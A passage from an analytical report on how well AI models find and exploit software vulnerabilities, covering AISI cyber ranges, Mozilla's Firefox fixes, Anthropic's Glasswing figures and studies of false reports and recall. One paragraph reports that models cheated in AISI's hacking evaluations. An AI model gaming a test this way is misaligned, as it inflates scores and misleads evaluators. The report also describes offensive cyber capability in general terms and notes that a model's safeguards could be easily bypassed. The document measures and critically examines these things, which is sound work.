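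At that point the tests became too easy to measure the models well. The longest task was estimated to take a person 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. AISI had timed only a few people on these six tasks, so the human times are least reliable for the longest tasks.

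The method records a time for people and a success rate for models. "Sixteen minutes" therefore does not mean that the model took 16 minutes, or that an expert would have succeeded 80% of the time. On one reverse-engineering task that AISI put at about 12 expert hours, GPT-5.5 needed 10 minutes and 22 seconds, according to Digital Today. That is remarkably fast, but only the model's time was measured. The 12 hours is an estimate, and another expert might have needed six hours or given up.

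Skill labels have a similar gap. AISI calls a task "expert" if a person would need up to ten years of experience to do it, Computer Weekly reported. No model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The label doesn't include how often experts succeed on the same tasks, so this result alone can't show that the model is better than they are.

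Some successes may also overstate what the models can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. An answer reached by a shortcut doesn't show the skill the task was meant to test, and it inflates the model's score unless the evaluators notice and discount it.

These tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems, including some reverse engineering. They resemble searching source code about as much as contest puzzles do. The results make it likely that the newest models would beat many professionals on short, well-defined problems, but only a contest could confirm this.

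### Whole simulated networks

AISI also builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The first, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed a second range that no model had solved. Nobody was defending either network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

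AISI then spent five months on a harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the security company SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models got in on every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

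The five hours in that headline was the time of the fastest run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some reports contrasted the five hours with the five months that people had spent on the network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those months were spent building it. No human attackers took part, so there is no human time or success rate to compare with the models'.

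Specialists designed and reviewed the network to keep attackers out, and the models still found ways in, which is the closest the test comes to comparing them with people. But a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and some of the usual Windows protections. The network was smaller than most real ones, and nobody was watching it or responding to the attack.

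Zero Energy is still closer to vulnerability research than the earlier ranges, because the models' work resembled how a researcher looks for an unknown flaw. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. The result is good evidence of what the models can do, but without a human result for comparison, it cannot directly support any of the four versions of the claim.

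A test by the security company Irregular comes closer still, because it asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates by difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Either there were too few challenges for the difference to mean much, or the difficulty labels do not match what is difficult for a model. The zeros at the elite level suggest that some vulnerability research was still beyond it. The comparison was only between two models, so it does not show whether the best specialists would have solved those challenges.

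## Previously unknown flaws that models found in real software

People have been inspecting some software for decades. Its developers review the code, outsiders look for flaws to earn rewards, and fuzzers run on it continuously. When a model finds a flaw in such software, all of them had missed it. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason for testing Mythos Preview on operating systems and browsers, where almost all the easy flaws are gone and the remaining ones are therefore hard to find.

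That makes it a hard but uncontrolled test. Suppose a program once had 100 flaws, people found and fixed 90, and a model then finds five of the last ten. Finding those five is impressive, but the other 90 are gone, so nobody can check how many of them the model would have missed. Nobody has paid a new team of people to search the same code on the same budget either, and that team might also have found five.

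A flaw can stay in a program for 20 years because nobody looked for it, so its age alone doesn't show that it was hard to find.

### Firefox

Some of the best evidence comes from the Firefox browser, because its developer, Mozilla, confirmed the flaws and does not sell the model. In early 2026 Anthropic searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 reports. According to Carlini and colleagues, every one was a real bug. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the search led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The other reports may have concerned bugs that did not affect security, or Mozilla may have fixed them in other releases.

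Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives their severity:

| Severity | What it means | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| High | Normal use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw | 180 (66%) |
| Moderate | As above, but only if the victim takes unusual and complex steps | 80 (30%) |
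| Low | Annoying, but far from harming users | 11 (4%) |

Mozilla assigns these ratings mostly by symptoms. If a sanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla rates the flaw high and usually doesn't test whether an attack would work. A single high-rated flaw is rarely enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs each website in a sealed-off process called a sandbox, and the attacker needs another flaw to get out. The number of flaws an attacker could have used may therefore be well below 180.

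Mozilla normally keeps such reports private for months, but it published 12 of them early so that others could judge their quality. Two describe flaws that were 15 and 20 years old. In another, the browser stored a number about the rows of a web page's table in a space too small for very long tables, a flaw that fuzzers had missed for years.

A fourth flaw is more like the online shop that let any customer open any invoice. A less trusted part of Firefox could send any image to a more trusted part, which would then open it. This doesn't cause a crash. It is a weakness only because the trusted part should not accept images from that source, and Mozilla says this kind of reasoning is hard to automate. A commenter on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), wtarreau, who had seen a few of the model's reports, also wrote that it could find "complex logic bugs". This is thin evidence, but it suggests that the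 model can find more than memory errors.

Through 2025, Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox per month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, which Mozilla divides up as follows:

- 271 found with Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150
- 41 reported by outsiders
- about 37 found with Mythos Preview and fixed in other releases
- about 37 found with other models
- about 37 found in other ways, such as fuzzing

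Language models found roughly 345 of these, or four fifths, not counting any that outsiders found with a model's help. The 41 outside reports are the closest thing here to a human result, but nobody knows how many hours went into them, how many of the reporters used AI, or whether Mozilla's models would have found the same 41.

The jump from 22 fixes to 271 is also a poor measure of how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6. Mozilla credits both better models and much better techniques for using them. One LWN commenter complained that nobody had run the two models on the same code under the same conditions. Another replied, reasonably, that Mozilla's developers were trying to improve their browser rather than write an academic paper.

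Carlini and colleagues compared the models more fairly by running each one once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects that fuzzers already test regularly. They graded the crashes on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 produced at most about 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview produced 595. Mythos Preview also reached the top level, complete control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never reached it. Crashes are not the same as security fixes, but the fact that they only about doubled suggests that the better model explains only part of the twelvefold rise in Firefox security fixes.

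Mozilla also learned from the models' failures. Outside researchers had previously found a clever way to escape the sandbox, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block it. The models came up with the same method and, according to the logs, tried it many times, but the new design stopped them.

### Mozilla's two claims about people and the model

In April, Mozilla wrote that it knew of no kind of vulnerability, however complex, that people could find but Mythos Preview could not. It also wrote that it had not seen "any bugs that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher".

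The first statement is about which kinds of flaws the model can find. It would still be true if the model missed nine out of ten flaws of each kind, so we can't infer the model's recall rate from it. But if Mozilla is right, people can no longer assume that models find only simple textbook flaws and that finding the difficult kinds takes an expert.

The second statement means that the model's advantage is in finding more flaws, faster, rather than in finding flaws that people cannot. Carlini had the same impression in March. But "could have been found" is an easy standard to meet, because most flaws look findable once someone has explained them. No elite researcher had found and reported the 20-year-old flaw.

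LWN's commenters noted that finding a flaw and understanding it are separate abilities. A flaw might depend on such distant parts of a huge program that no person would ever come across it, yet still be easy to follow in a written report. Mozilla's engineers know that they could follow the reports, but they are making an informed guess when they say an elite researcher could have found the flaws. They add that developers design Firefox in separate parts so that people can reason about it, and warn that this may change as AI writes more of the code.

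If both statements are right, the best people and the model can find the same kinds of flaws, but differ in how many they find for the same time and money. Mozilla goes further and calls Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Its engineers have spent years examining those researchers' reports, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they were comparing finished reports, and did not test a researcher and the model on the same file for the same amount of time.

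The evidence that models outperform the best specialists is fairly strong for an entire browser. The model and Mozilla's harness produced 271 Firefox fixes in one release, while everyone outside Mozilla together accounted for 41 in the whole month. It is hard to believe that one person could have found 271 vulnerabilities in the same few weeks. Carlini guesses that he would still beat the model on a single small file, but this has not been tested.

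### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in it that would have let an attacker crash a machine over the network. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

Computers send data over a network in numbered pieces, and the receiver reports which pieces have arrived. OpenBSD kept a list of the gaps in what had arrived. Its code checked that the end of each reported range made sense but didn't check the start, which was usually harmless.

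The code that updated the list had a second mistake. In one situation, it would delete the only gap on the list and then try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, which crashed the machine. This could happen only if the same number was both very low and very high. Although that seemed impossible, a start number far outside the normal range could pass both tests, because computers store such numbers in a limited space and they wrap around like the mileage counter in an old car. The missing check let such a number in.

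A reader could see the danger only by combining the missing check, the handling of the list and the wrapping numbers, each of which looks nearly harmless alone. Many careful people had read OpenBSD's code in those 27 years, so the flaw's age is some evidence that it was hard to find.

The search took a thousand runs of the model, cost less than $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. A similar search of the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

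The professionals in the study of the university network earned $60 an hour. At that rate, $20,000 would pay for about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of work. Nobody has tested whether an expert would find the flaw in that time, so we can't conclude that the model was cheaper than a person. The $20,000 also seems to cover only the cost of running the model, not the wages of the people who built the harness and checked the results.

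This was the worst flaw found in the thousand runs. An attacker could have used it to crash a machine, but not to take it over.

### How many of the thousands are real

OpenBSD and Firefox are two well-documented cases. Anthropic could not describe most of the many flaws it reported in April because more than 99% were still unpatched. To support the number, Carlini and colleagues had outside contractors examine 198 reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this agreement held for the rest, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

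That condition may not hold. Anthropic sends contractors the most severe reports first, so the 198 reports were probably not a typical sample.

A larger check followed in May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a progress report on the programme that gives about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also run the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model had reported 23,019 flaws, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those:

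- 1,587 (90.6%) were real.
- 1,094 (62.4%) were real and deserved a rating of high or critical.

Nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them. That is much worse than the 89% exact agreement in the smaller sample, and the larger sample is more reliable. If the unchecked reports are as accurate as the checked ones, almost 3,900 of the 6,202 are real flaws of high or critical severity.

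Maintainers may be less likely than contractors to rate a flaw as severe. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers Anthropic's public record of these flaws into the autumn.

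| | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Share of checked findings judged valid | 91.4% | 94.2% |

VulnCheck calls the November totals a "staggering failure" and notes that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. It also asks how the share of valid findings can rise when the number of recorded duplicates has grown from two in September to more than 1,600.

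Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and found an answer to each complaint. The figure of 217 includes only entries that the record marks as fixed. Anthropic separately counts 629 flaws for which the maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic considers a report valid if the model described a real flaw, even if the report is a duplicate or the maintainers decide not to fix the flaw.

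The 94.2% also covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had checked, which is 17% of the total, and there is no figure for the rest.

### curl and the Linux kernel

Many volunteers who maintain open-source software first encountered AI through worthless bug reports. Mozilla explains that these were a burden because anyone can have a model invent a "problem" with little effort, but a developer needs a long time to refute it. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), maintainers have since gone from receiving "mostly slop" to receiving high-quality reports. Anthropic links to a July 2025 post by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, for the slop, and to a message on a Linux kernel mailing list for the high-quality reports.

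Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview also found and exploited several flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. Some depended on two tasks happening in the wrong order. Such flaws are hard to spot by reading the code, because each task looks correct by itself.

Stenberg's experience with curl is more mixed than Anthropic's summary suggests. Cornelißen recounts that in May 2026 Stenberg received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview, and that one low-severity vulnerability remained after hours of checking.

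A later batch of 34 published reports from Anthropic did no better. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to judge nine. They had therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 they had judged. These figures come from a LinkedIn post by Stenberg that Cornelißen was unable to see. On October 26, the curl project stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

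A report that is "not a vulnerability" can still describe a real bug, so the 24% does not directly contradict Anthropic's 94.2%. But the two figures show how much depends on who is judging and what they are asked to confirm. (False reports in general are a matter for the next section.)

The small number of finds may mean that the model is poor at finding flaws in curl, or that curl has few serious flaws left after years of careful work. It is unclear which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many flaws curl still contains.

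### A Chinese model

In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 and announced that it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Of these, 1,097 were medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Antipov (2026) adds in *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5* that the oldest flaw dates from 1981 and that the average age is 26.6 years. This average is about the age of the OpenBSD flaw, which Anthropic had presented as exceptional.

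An average that high suggests that the searchers concentrated on old code, and people may have stopped looking at some of it long ago. Age is therefore weaker evidence that these flaws were hard to find than it was in OpenBSD.

It is also unclear how much of the work GLM-5.3 did. Antipov attributes the discoveries to the GLM family of models, which would include earlier versions. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists two universities and several security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, that worked on the project. It calls the vulnerabilities "verified" without identifying who verified them. Because so many specialists were involved, the total does not show how many vulnerabilities the model would have found alone.

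Still, a competitor has partly backed up Zhipu's claims. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model and found it close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Anthropic has little reason to flatter Zhipu, though it may have reasons to stress the danger, since it also reported that users could easily get around the model's safeguards. The test covered building attacks, so it does not confirm the 2,436 finds, but it does make it less likely that only one company's model can do this kind of work.

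### How many flaws AI had found by autumn 2026

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a study by the company's threat analysts, reports that companies published 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Greig (2026), in *Google*, notes that many of these came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink. The numbers had also been rising steeply before models were any good at finding vulnerabilities, with submissions to the National Vulnerability Database growing by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

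Published vulnerabilities still rose sharply after April. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted about 1,550 high and critical vulnerabilities published by notable organizations in June and about 2,500 in July. The July figure was about five times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Companies found many of these vulnerabilities in their own products. Google reported 401 of the 433 Chrome vulnerabilities that July, according to Carrier Management (2026). The timing suggests that AI caused the rise, though companies may also have assigned more people to the search.

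Google's analysts also compared the flaws that AI had probably found with all the others. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the results:

| | Probably found by AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Allow an attacker to run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |

The flaws AI finds are more often medium risk, and less often low risk, than the flaws people find. About 3% are above medium risk in both groups. Google thinks much of the difference in severity reflects where researchers point their agents. Someone who sends an agent to search critical infrastructure will find more serious flaws than someone who scans everything, however good the agent is.

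Google says that public data undercounts the flaws that AI has found. In Firefox, for example, counting CVE IDs understates the total because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself under shared IDs. In Firefox 150, three IDs covered 316 bugs, including the 271 from Mythos Preview.

By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE IDs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 up to then. This count includes only flaws publicly credited to the company. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also use the model on their own software, and Cornelißen points out that the flaws they find and quietly fix do not appear in Anthropic's record.

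### The dispute over hype

The most obvious reason for doubt is that the company announcing the finds also sells the model. Readers of Bruce Schneier's blog and of LWN noted that Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to impress. Zhipu was also launching a product. VulnCheck, a critic, has a commercial interest too, and ends its criticism with an advertisement for its own services.

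In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that there was "something fishy" about the data. He considered it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. At that point, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

Publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, which is a good reason to keep the details secret. Carlini and colleagues conceded in April that the secrecy made their claims hard to check. As a partial remedy, they published digital fingerprints of some of the documents that described secret flaws. Changing one letter of a document changes its fingerprint, so once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can confirm that it existed in April. Until then, readers cannot tell from a fingerprint whether the flaw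 is real.

By late July, critics had a stronger complaint. Anthropic had not updated its public record since launching it in May, and more than 150 findings had passed the company's own disclosure deadline, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who keeps the count of Anthropic's CVE IDs, reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the first update came in early September.

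The word "zero-day" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Carlini and colleagues, like many researchers, use it for any previously unknown flaw, while Greig uses it for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them. A headline about thousands of zero-days could therefore mean thousands of undiscovered flaws or thousands of attacks. Mozilla called its announcement "The zero-days are numbered", but it gives its "critical" rating to flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to have used. None of the 271 flaws had that rating, so there is no sign that any of them was a zero-day by Greig's definition.

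Critics also point out that few of the flaws have done any harm. The Next Web reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. "We just aren't seeing the numbers to back up the doom and gloom prophets," Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro told Carrier Management. The low rate is a fair answer to predictions of disaster, but it hardly measures how well models find flaws, because a flaw that Mozilla fixes before any attacker learns of it is never counted as exploited.

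Schneier said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One of his readers objected that nobody could know this without the unreleased data. On LWN, a commenter cited an article by the security start-up AISLE, which reported that much smaller models could recognize a flaw that Anthropic had publicized. Another commenter replied that AISLE had given the models the faulty function in isolation and explained where its input came from, while Mythos Preview had found the flaw unaided in the full program. The first commenter then agreed that AISLE's test did not refute Anthropic's result.

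If Schneier is right that several other models are as good as Mythos Preview, that would be bad for Anthropic's marketing, but it would strengthen the case that language models in general are good at finding vulnerabilities. Garrity, one of Anthropic's most persistent critics, acknowledges in VulnCheck's November article that AI is an effective tool for finding vulnerabilities, and says this goes well beyond any single model.

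Later disclosures have resolved the most basic doubt, which was whether the flaws are real. Mozilla fixed hundreds of them and published a sample of the reports. Maintainers of other open-source projects had released fixes for 629 flaws by November, a figure that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeats at the end of that month. So many developers with no stake in Anthropic are very unlikely to have written patches for problems that didn't exist.

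Schneier's tone had changed by November. In *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026), he quoted a social media comment that people had found 3% of all the critical bugs in recorded history within the previous month, and added, "It is a new world out there." The comment gave no source for the 3%. Schneier did not withdraw his complaint about Anthropic's data.

The critics were largely right about severity. The outside reviewers confirmed far fewer high and critical ratings than the model had assigned, and curl's developers have not confirmed any flaw above low severity.

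Anthropic wrote in October that it did not have enough people to check what its models find, and by November more than 31,000 findings were waiting for review. If the unchecked findings are as good as the checked ones, most of them are real. But reviewers started with the reports that looked most serious, so the checked findings may not be representative. Reviewers would need to check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many are real.

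## False reports, missed flaws and what different searchers find

A list of a thousand real flaws shows that a searcher can find flaws, but not how many false reports the searcher also made, how many flaws they missed, or whether someone else would have found the same thousand.

### Precision, recall rate and overlap

Precision is the share of a searcher's reports that are correct. Recall is the share of the flaws present that the searcher finds. Overlap between two searchers is the number of flaws both found, divided by the number at least one found.

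In a hypothetical program with 30 flaws, a person submits 12 reports and a model submits 90, and each correctly identifies 9 flaws. Both have a recall of 30%, but the person's precision is 75% and the model's is 10%. If three of the flaws are the same, they find 15 between them, and the overlap is 3 of 15, or 20%.

They each found nine flaws, but that count doesn't include the model's 81 false reports, which somebody had to read, or the 15 flaws that neither found. It also doesn't show that each found six flaws the other missed.

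Anyone can estimate precision by checking a random sample of reports. Recall is much harder to estimate because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. Epoch AI wrote that every existing test of how well models find vulnerabilities in source code had become too easy for the best ones, which is partly why it counted published vulnerabilities instead.

The number of false reports is also hard to learn from a company's announcement, because the company has usually filtered them out. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* complains that "we have been shown a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and asks for the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. Anthropic's early figure, that contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings, does not give that rate.

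### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep

Google's comparison of the fuzzer Fuzzilli with the language-model system Big Sleep, on new code in Chrome's JavaScript engine, is a good example of how the winner can change with the measure. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually picks up a change within hours. Big Sleep reads the new changes once a day and writes a test case for each bug it finds. Both file their reports through the same automatic service. Groß counted the reports from April to September 2026 in three ways:

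| What counts | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep wins the first count, Fuzzilli wins the second by almost two to one, and Big Sleep is slightly ahead in the third.

Big Sleep's 441 reports include many problems with how the engine was configured. In one case, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not work properly yet. Groß considers these reports legitimate but says they have little effect on real-world security.

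The second count includes many duplicates. One flaw can crash a program in slightly different ways, and the automatic service may then file it twice. In May, the service filed a report from Fuzzilli and closed it the same day without any developer touching it. A fix for another report had most likely already removed the flaw.

For the third count, Groß left out duplicates and reports of intended behaviour, and required at least one fix that referred to the report. About 21% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports and 47% of Big Sleep's met these criteria. These percentages understate precision, since a duplicate still describes a real flaw. The third count is the most useful, but its lead of 45 to 37 could be due to chance. Groß did not compare costs, because Google had not tuned either system to find bugs cheaply.

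The two systems also reported largely different bugs, with an overlap of only 25%. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that after one system reports a flaw, developers can fix it before the other has a chance to find it. Google therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate which ones both systems could find. Those experiments gave an overlap of about 60%.

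Even at 60%, many vulnerabilities could be found by only one system. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a similar result for Java programs. On a set of known vulnerabilities, the team's language-model system triggered 35 of the 46 that a fuzzer called Jazzer had missed. The model could work out which inputs would pass a program's checks, while random changes rarely produced such inputs.

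A model can therefore be worth using even if it finds fewer flaws than a professional, as long as it finds different ones. A professional who finds fewer flaws than a model may likewise find some that the model would have missed.

### How many reports are false

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) made the largest comparison of false reports across models. They ran 24 combinations of model and harness, twice each, on about 150 files from a program that passes requests to language models. The program's vulnerabilities were not public, so the models could not have memorized descriptions of them.

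An ordinary scanner first picked out suspicious files. The model investigated them, then reviewed its own findings in a separate session and discarded those it judged false. A model from a different family reviewed each new finding that remained, and the finding counted as real only if a working demonstration succeeded on a local copy of the program. Together, all the runs found 265 distinct security flaws.

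The share of reports that were false or that the researchers could not confirm ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%. These six models show the spread:

| Model | Real flaws per run | False or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% |
| Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50 | 5.5% |

GLM-5.3 found the most flaws. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 had the smallest share of false reports but found fewer than half as many flaws as GLM-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on both measures, so a model can find many flaws without producing many false reports.

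These rates would be higher if the models had not reviewed their own findings, but in doing so they also rejected real flaws. In the 24 runs that Galea Curmi and Wilde examined more closely, the models rejected 1,232 reports, 680 of which were correct. Many of those 680 were duplicates of findings the models had kept. Not counting duplicates, the models kept 3,979 real findings, including ordinary bugs, and rejected 455, or about one in ten.

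False reports matter a great deal to the claim that models find more flaws for the money. If a professional earning $60 an hour spends an hour on each report, a real flaw costs about $64 with DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and about $92 with MiniMax-M3. The models account for only 50 and 28 cents of those totals, respectively. At these prices, switching to a more precise model saves far more than switching to a cheaper one.

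The study covers only one program and had no human searchers. The models also ran in several different harnesses, so the table ranks combinations of model and harness. The professionals on the university network were right in 97% of their reports, and the most precise models here come close to that, but the two tasks were very different.

### Judging a piece of code in isolation

Models raise far more false alarms when they judge a function (a short, named piece of a program) without seeing the rest of the program. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave six general-purpose models 150 samples of C, Java and Python code and asked whether each sample was vulnerable. The models flagged 15% to 46% of the harmless samples.

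The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 correspond to flagging 72 of 78 vulnerable samples and 31 of 72 harmless ones, a recall of 92% and a precision of 70%. That precision depends on about half the samples being vulnerable, and flaws are much rarer in real programs. If one function in a thousand had a flaw, a model that flagged 43% of harmless functions would raise about 430 false alarms for every real flaw.

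This is why the share of harmless code that a model flags is a poor guide to the share of its reports that are false. An agent searching a real program doesn't have to judge every function. It can also look up where a function's input comes from, which often determines whether the function is dangerous.

Dahiya and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are unfit for security work and promote their own model, which flagged 9.7% of the harmless samples and performed best overall. They also present a system and write that its confirmation step "cannot produce false positives by construction", yet they report a false positive rate of up to 20% for that system. Their numbers for other companies' models are useful, but their conclusion that security needs specialized models deserves some suspicion.

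The security company ZeroPath got a similar result with Opus 4.6. The model found 25% to 29% of a set of known vulnerabilities, depending on the method, and up to 60% of the functions received at least one finding that may have been false. A more structured method reduced this to about 40%. ZeroPath also sells a security product, but it was impressed that the model caught any of these flaws, because human reviewers had let all of them into widely used software. The test can't show whether the model is better than human reviewers, since it left out every flaw they had caught.

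### Why a sanitizer removes most false reports

False reports almost disappear when a sanitizer checks the result. An agent may guess wrong a hundred times, but maintainers see only the guess that the sanitizer confirmed. So the near-perfect precision of many memory-flaw reports is a result of the whole system, and we can infer little from it about how often the model's first guess is right.

Some false reports remain because a crash can be real without being a vulnerability. For example, the test code may have used a function in a way its documentation forbids. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an automated bug-finding system that reproduces each crash twice, once with the original test code and once through the functions ordinary programs use. It then compares the crash with the maintainers' account of which attacks they want to prevent. In one campaign, the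 system dropped 52 crashes and its developers filed 30 vulnerabilities. The developers put the rate of false reports at under 5%.

Checks like these don't work for a flaw such as the online shop's. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, point out that triggering a logic bug often produces no distinctive sign while the program runs, so the low false-report rates for memory flaws may not hold for logic bugs.

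### How many flaws the searchers miss

Measuring a recall rate requires knowing how many flaws there are to find, and the easiest way to know is to plant them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of real C and Java code for the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The contestants were fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and repair flaws. They found 54 of the 70, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, for a recall rate of 77%.

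DARPA also announced the result as 54 flaws found in 63 challenges. Those challenges contained 70 flaws, so 54 out of 63, or 86%, is not the recall rate.

The 77% is for all the finalists combined, so no single system found more than that, and most of them probably found less. The systems also used older techniques alongside language models, and planted flaws may not resemble the ones programmers make by accident. The systems found 18 real flaws that had not been planted, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

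The cost also depends on what is counted. The presentation gives about $152 per successful task, but a task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a repair, an assessment of a bug report, or a combination. The finalists spent $359,000 in total on computing and models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found, though the money also paid for the repairs.

Even several good systems together missed almost a quarter of the flaws in the 2025 contest. No people searched the same code, so there is no human recall rate for comparison.

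In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, the best combination was GLM-5.3 with its harness, which found 160 of the 265 known flaws (60%) over two runs. Its true recall is lower if the program contains flaws that no model found. Repeating a search helps because the same model finds some different flaws each time. GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in its first run and 115 in its second, but only 82 in both.

Ecologists use numbers like these to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. If the second search finds the same share of the first search's flaws as of all flaws, then

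total = (first search × second search) ÷ found by both

For GLM-5.3, this gives 127 × 115 ÷ 82, or about 178 flaws. But the models together found 265, so the estimate is much too low. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. Two runs of one model break both assumptions because they tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. A model that keeps finding the same flaws may seem to have found nearly everything when it hasn't.

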